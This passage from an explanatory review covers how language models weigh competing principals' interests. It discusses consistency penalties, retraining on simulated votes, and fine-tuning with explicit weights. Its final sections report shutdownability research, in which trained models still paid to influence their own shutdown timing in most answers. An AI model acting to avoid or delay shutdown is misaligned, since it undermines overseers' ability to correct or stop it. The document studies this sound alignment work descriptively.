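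OpenAI's order of priority applies to instructions, not to people's welfare. The company's hard rules override anything a user asks for, but many of its other policies are defaults that users can change. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to mock them, and the model should generally do so despite a default against abuse. Whether OpenAI or the user prevails therefore depends on the level OpenAI assigned to its rule, so estimates of the weight given to OpenAI would differ from one conflict to the next.

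The order also gives little guidance for Ana and Ben, who are both users. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an edition from early 2025, when instructions are at the same level, explicit ones override implicit ones, and then later ones override earlier ones. This is sensible when one person changes their mind. But if a model applied it to two people, it would follow Ben's request whenever he spoke last, even if that saved him one hour and lost Ana three. If Ana spoke last, it would follow her request even if that saved her one hour and lost Ben three. No fixed weights on Ana's and Ben's time fit both choices, even though the model would be following its instructions exactly.

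### The experiment that is still missing

None of these studies varies the stakes while a model repeatedly trades one principal's interests against another's. Yang and colleagues leave general ways of combining preferences for later work. The budget experiments with GPT-3.5 did vary the price of helping, but the decision-maker was one of the two parties.

A suitable experiment would give an assistant two users, Ana and Ben, with equal authority and no rule for choosing between them. Each day it would have one free block of time, which it could use to save hours for either Ana or Ben. The researchers would vary widely how many hours each user could save and tell the assistant how much an hour is worth to each. If the assistant gives Ana's interests one and a half times as much weight as Ben's and an hour is worth the same to both, it should be indifferent between saving Ana two hours and saving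 Ben three, and between saving Ana four and saving Ben six.

The researchers would then estimate the ratio from some of the choices and use it to predict the rest. They would swap the names, titles and order of speaking, change the kind of work, and repeat the test both in long projects and in separate conversations. If the ratio moved from 1.5 to 0.7 when Ben spoke first, that would be strong evidence against stable weights. A change between reports and slides would also be strong evidence against them, unless the assistant had reason to think the hours were worth different amounts.

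Some choices would need to offer partial help to both users, and others a lottery. An assistant that trades off Ana's gain against Ben's at a constant rate when it can help only one of them might still prefer an equal split to a larger total. If tiny gains for one user always beat large gains for the other, the assistant would be putting one user strictly first. The researchers would also compare the quality of the finished work, because an assistant could divide its hours by a consistent rule and still take more care over Ana's reports than Ben's data.

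## Attempts to train consistency in or out

Most of the experiments so far tested models as their developers released them. Researchers can also retrain a model to make its choices more or less consistent. Success would show that training can produce a utility function or prevent one. It wouldn't show what ordinary training does, because developers usually have other goals.

### Penalties for inconsistent answers

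Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes training language models with penalties computed from their own answers. The proposal relies on representation theorems, which show that choices satisfy certain axioms if and only if they maximise some objective. A developer could therefore push a model towards having an objective without specifying one or collecting human ratings.

For budget choices, the penalty is 1 minus the efficiency index that researchers use to measure departures from GARP. In the earlier example, where the assistant has 12 credits a day, it would work like this:

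1. The developer writes two budget problems. An hour of help costs 1 credit for Ana and 2 for Ben on Monday, and the reverse on Tuesday.
2. The model answers both. Suppose it again buys 5 hours for the colleague whose hours cost more that day and 2 for the other.
3. A program computes the index, which is 0.75 for these choices, so the penalty is 0.25.
4. The developer adds the penalty to whatever else the training minimises and updates the model.

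Suppose the updates gradually move credits towards whichever colleague's hours are cheaper that day. When the model buys 3 hours for that colleague and 4½ for the other, each purchase would have cost 10½ of the 12 credits on the other day, so the index rises to 0.875 and the penalty falls to 0.125. When it buys 4 hours for each, the penalty reaches zero and stops affecting the model. But many other rules also have a penalty of zero:

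| Rule | Monday (Ana, Ben) | Tuesday (Ana, Ben) | Fixed weights on hours that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal hours | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | None |
| Half the credits on each | 6, 3 | 3, 6 | None |
| All credits on the cheaper colleague | 12, 0 | 0, 12 | Any ratio from 1:2 to 2:1 |
| All credits on Ana | 12, 0 | 6, 0 | Ana counts at least twice as much |

The penalty doesn't determine the weights, or even require the weights on hours to be fixed. Andrews says a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible goals, and intends the penalties to supplement other training.

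He describes two more penalties. One measures how much money a bettor could be sure of winning from a model's stated probabilities. If the model says that a client has a 60% chance of replying on time and a 50% chance of replying late, someone who bets equally against both wins 5 cents per dollar staked, whatever the client does. The other checks whether one set of beliefs and one utility function together explain how a model divides money among possible events. It covers only money, so it would have to be extended to handle benefits to several people.

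Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions and testing its consistency within that role. This is sensible because a model playing a grocery shopper and then a pension manager has no reason to make the same choices in both roles. But a model that favoured Ana 3:1 as an office assistant and Ben 3:1 as a project manager could show no inconsistency within either role. Andrews requires consistency only within each kind of decision, so the weights could also differ between reports and slides. A developer who wanted the same weights for both would have to put them in the same batch. Within a batch, Andrews would count it as a violation if rewording a problem changed the model's answer, which would address much of the instability that other researchers have found.

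*Revealed Rationality* is a proposal and reports no training run. The training results Andrews cites are about beliefs. Betz and Richardson made the probabilities of small language models more coherent by training them on their own outputs. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned models on the predictions of a program that applies Bayes' rule, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate network to read probabilities from a language model's internal representations, requiring the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. The resulting probabilities were more coherent and more accurate. These results make it plausible that training could also reduce contradictions in a model's preferences, but trading one person's hours against another's is a different task from estimating probabilities.

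Simple budget problems may also leave little inconsistency to correct. GPT-3.5's average index was above 0.997 in all four kinds of task, so its average penalty would have been below 0.003. Andrews expects the penalty to have more effect with more goods and more budgets, where contradictions are easier to find. An assistant shared by ten people would be such a case.

### Retraining on the votes of simulated citizens

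Mazeika and colleagues did retrain a model's preferences. They wanted Llama-3.1-8B to choose as a citizens' assembly would, and used a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, to play the citizens:

1. They drew profiles from American census data, including each person's age, occupation, income and state. They then made each citizen a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability.
2. They wrote 12,746 questions that each compared two outcomes, and had six citizens vote on each.
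3. They used the vote shares as targets. If four of the six citizens preferred A, the training error was smallest when Llama-3.1-8B gave A a probability of two-thirds. A second term in the error kept the model's activations on ordinary text close to what they had been.
4. They trained the model on 10,196 of the questions and tested it on the other 2,550.

The model agreed with the majority of citizens on 73.2% of the test questions before training and 90.6% afterwards. This is a large change from a simple method, but all the questions came from the same 373 outcomes. Each outcome appeared in about 68 questions on average, so the test mostly presented familiar outcomes in new pairs. Mazeika and colleagues also report that the model's political bias visibly decreased, which they take as evidence that the training generalised.

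The researchers tested whether the model used its utilities when it answered freely by asking open questions, such as which painting it would save from a museum fire, and counting how often it named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models they tested did so more than 60% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B did so 36.6% of the time before retraining and 30.0% afterwards. The researchers describe this behavior as mostly preserved, but the new utilities failed to predict about 70% of the model's free answers.

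The researchers' choices also affected whose views counted. They fixed the ratio of Democrats to Republicans at one to one, and they instructed simulated Democrats not to assume far-left views and simulated Republicans not to assume moderate ones.

Averaging votes has the same weakness as training a reward model on pooled comparisons. If the Bradley–Terry formula gives each citizen's probability of voting for an option, the vote shares roughly follow an equally weighted sum of their utilities only when little is at stake for anyone. When the stakes are high, a minority that cares much more can lose, because no one's probability of voting for an option can exceed 1, however much they care.

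The targets may not fit a single ranking. Suppose the citizens split evenly among the three rankings that gave the company directors their circular majorities. Then two-thirds prefer X to Y, two-thirds Y to Z, and two-thirds Z to X. A model trained to match these vote shares perfectly would have circular preferences too, yet it would score perfectly for agreement with the majority. Mazeika and colleagues' accuracy figure therefore shows that they changed the model's preferences, but not that the new ones are coherent.

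### Training with explicit weights

A developer could instead choose the weights and train a model to apply them. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes an attempt of this kind with GPT-4o. The researchers fine-tuned it on choices in a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves after the other. They generated the choices from one of two utility functions. One counts only the player's own payoff. The other, taken from a model in behavioural economics called *homo moralis*, also counts what the player would get if the opponent acted the same way. Its standard form is

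(1 − κ) × own payoff, given what the opponent is likely to do + κ × own payoff if the opponent did the same

where κ is a number from 0 to 1.

In a simple version of the game, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player who expects the opponent to cooperate half the time would average 1.5 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the opponent made the same choice as the player, cooperating would yield 3 and defecting 1. With weight κ on the second case and 1 − κ on the first, the player should cooperate if κ is above 3/7. The formula doesn't include the opponent's payoff, so κ isn't a weight on another person's welfare. A model trained this way might cooperate more without giving any weight to what the other player receives.

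All the fine-tuning data came from this one type of game, and both types of player had the same fixed beliefs about their opponents. A model could reproduce the training choices by learning κ or just by learning when to cooperate in this game. Telling these apart would require estimating κ from the model's choices in games with different payoffs and opponents, then comparing the estimates with the value used in training.

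For the shared assistant, a developer could train several copies of one base model, each with a different weight on Ana's hours. Suppose one option saves Ana two hours, the other saves Ben three, and the reward for each option is the hours it saves times the weight of whoever gets them. Ben's weight is 1. As before, the base model picks Ana's option 80% of the time and β, the strength of the pull towards the base model, is 1. At the optimum, the copies behave like this:

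| Ana's weight in training | Reward for Ana's option minus reward for Ben's | How often the copy picks Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 60% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | 92% |

Each of these percentages reflects both the weight and the base model's preference for Ana, so one percentage alone isn't enough to infer the weight. Comparing the copies cancels out that preference. Each increase of 0.5 in Ana's weight should multiply the odds of choosing her by e, or about 2.7. If the comparison gave the same factor for a kind of work that wasn't in the training, that would be good evidence that the copies had learned a general weight on Ana's hours.

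### Training agents not to rank some outcomes

Researchers have also tried to train agents to have incomplete preferences. Thornley and four colleagues argue in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* that an agent that prefers to run for longer may resist being shut down. They therefore want an agent that has preferences between courses of action of the same length, but none between a shorter course and a longer one. They say that an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and has no preference if it chooses at random.

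They trained simple agents to collect coins on a small grid, where pressing a button postpones shutdown. In their main example, the best coin an agent can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. They group runs on the same grid into a series, and the reward for a coin of value c in the i-th run is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

- λ is a constant between 0 and 1, and they used 0.9.
- N is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the same length as this one.
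- k is the number of possible lengths, here 2.
- m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, so the best short run and the best long run both give c/m = 1.

Suppose there are two runs and the agent always collects the best coin. The first run earns 1. The second earns about 0.95 if it has the same length as the first, and about 1.05 if it doesn't. The agent would do best to alternate, but it can't see or remember which lengths it chose before. If it always picks the long run, it earns 1.949 in total. If it picks a length at random with equal odds each time, it earns 2.001 on average. The researchers prove that every optimal policy under this reward chooses evenly at random between lengths and does as well as possible in each.

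Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice between lengths, which measures how random that choice is. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and 1 if it picks each half the time. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. After training, the agents averaged 0.995 for neutrality and 0.900 for usefulness. Agents trained with an ordinary reward averaged 0.199 and 0.936.

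Developers of a more capable system may not know m, so the researchers also trained agents without dividing by it. One length always offered a coin worth 1, while the other offered a coin worth from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. Even in the least random of these cases, the agents chose the less favoured length at least one time in nine.

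Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks, training them on 976 grids and testing them on 200 others. In April they also reported a neutrality of 0.96 for a language model they had fine-tuned. They later found that the order of the options had partly affected their language-model results, a problem that also occurs in forced-choice experiments. A revised forum post from October, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports new results. The networks had a neutrality of about 0.75 on the test grids, compared with 0 for networks trained with an ordinary reward. They also scored higher on usefulness, at 0.74, while the networks trained with an ordinary reward scored 0.67 or 0.64, depending on the training algorithm.

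For the new language-model experiments, the researchers wrote 2,048 prompts about tasks such as analysing a dataset. In a typical prompt, the model can choose to be shut down after 50,000 steps and deliver an analysis that scores 5 or 3, or to be shut down after 100,000 steps and deliver one that scores 9 or 7. The reward encourages it to choose at random between the 5 and the 9 and to avoid the 3 and the 7. This time they shuffled the options. They then tested four models on kinds of task that weren't in the training prompts.

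They also tested whether the models would accept lower scores to influence when they were shut down. In one example, a model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, when its work would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, when it would score 9. It can spend time on a script that cuts the chance of an early shutdown to 25%, but this lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, although the work scores lower whether shutdown is early or late. An agent with no preference about when it is shut down should not spend time on the script. In a further test, the gain in expected score was smaller, typically 0.4 points.

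| Model | Reward | Neutrality | Pays to influence shutdown | Pays when the gain is small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Ordinary | 0.03 | 87.0% | 70.9% |
| | New | 0.80 | 67.7% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Ordinary | 0.02 | 98.4% | 90.7% |
| | New | 0.76 | 93.4% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | Ordinary | 0.06 | 86.1% | 75.7% |
| | New | 0.65 | 66.2% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Ordinary | 0.04 | 94.4% | 92.9% |
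| | New | 0.88 | 75.4% | 71.2% |

The training worked well on choices like those in the prompts. The researchers sampled only eight answers per prompt, so a model that chose perfectly evenly would still have scored only about 0.90 for neutrality. The models' answers stayed almost as random when the researchers kept the order of the options fixed. The training had a much weaker effect on gambles. On the main test, all four models still paid to influence shutdown in about two-thirds of answers or more, as a model that maximised its expected score would.

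The drop doesn't seem to come from noise alone. Noise would move a model's choices towards 50%, but Qwen and Granite fell below 50% when the gain was small. The retrained models still took the action in 95% to 100% of cases where it improved the work at one shutdown time without harming it at the other.

An agent trained this way might still end up with something like fixed weights. Thornley (2025) proves that, under some further conditions, an agent with no preferences between different lengths maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. In the example with the script, it would compare 3 + 9 with 1 + 7 and refuse. Each total has one term for each shutdown time, and the scale of the utilities at each time acts as a weight. An agent can therefore leave some guaranteed outcomes unranked and still add up utilities when it chooses between gambles.

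A developer could in principle adapt the reward to the shared assistant by reducing it each time the assistant helped the same colleague again. The assistant would learn to choose between Ana and Ben at random and do its best work for whichever it picked. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that Cullen and colleagues measure performance relative to the length the agent chose. The equivalent measure here would compare the assistant's work with the best it could do for the colleague it chose. If the assistant could save Ana two hours or Ben four, choosing at random would save three on average and still earn a perfect score for usefulness.
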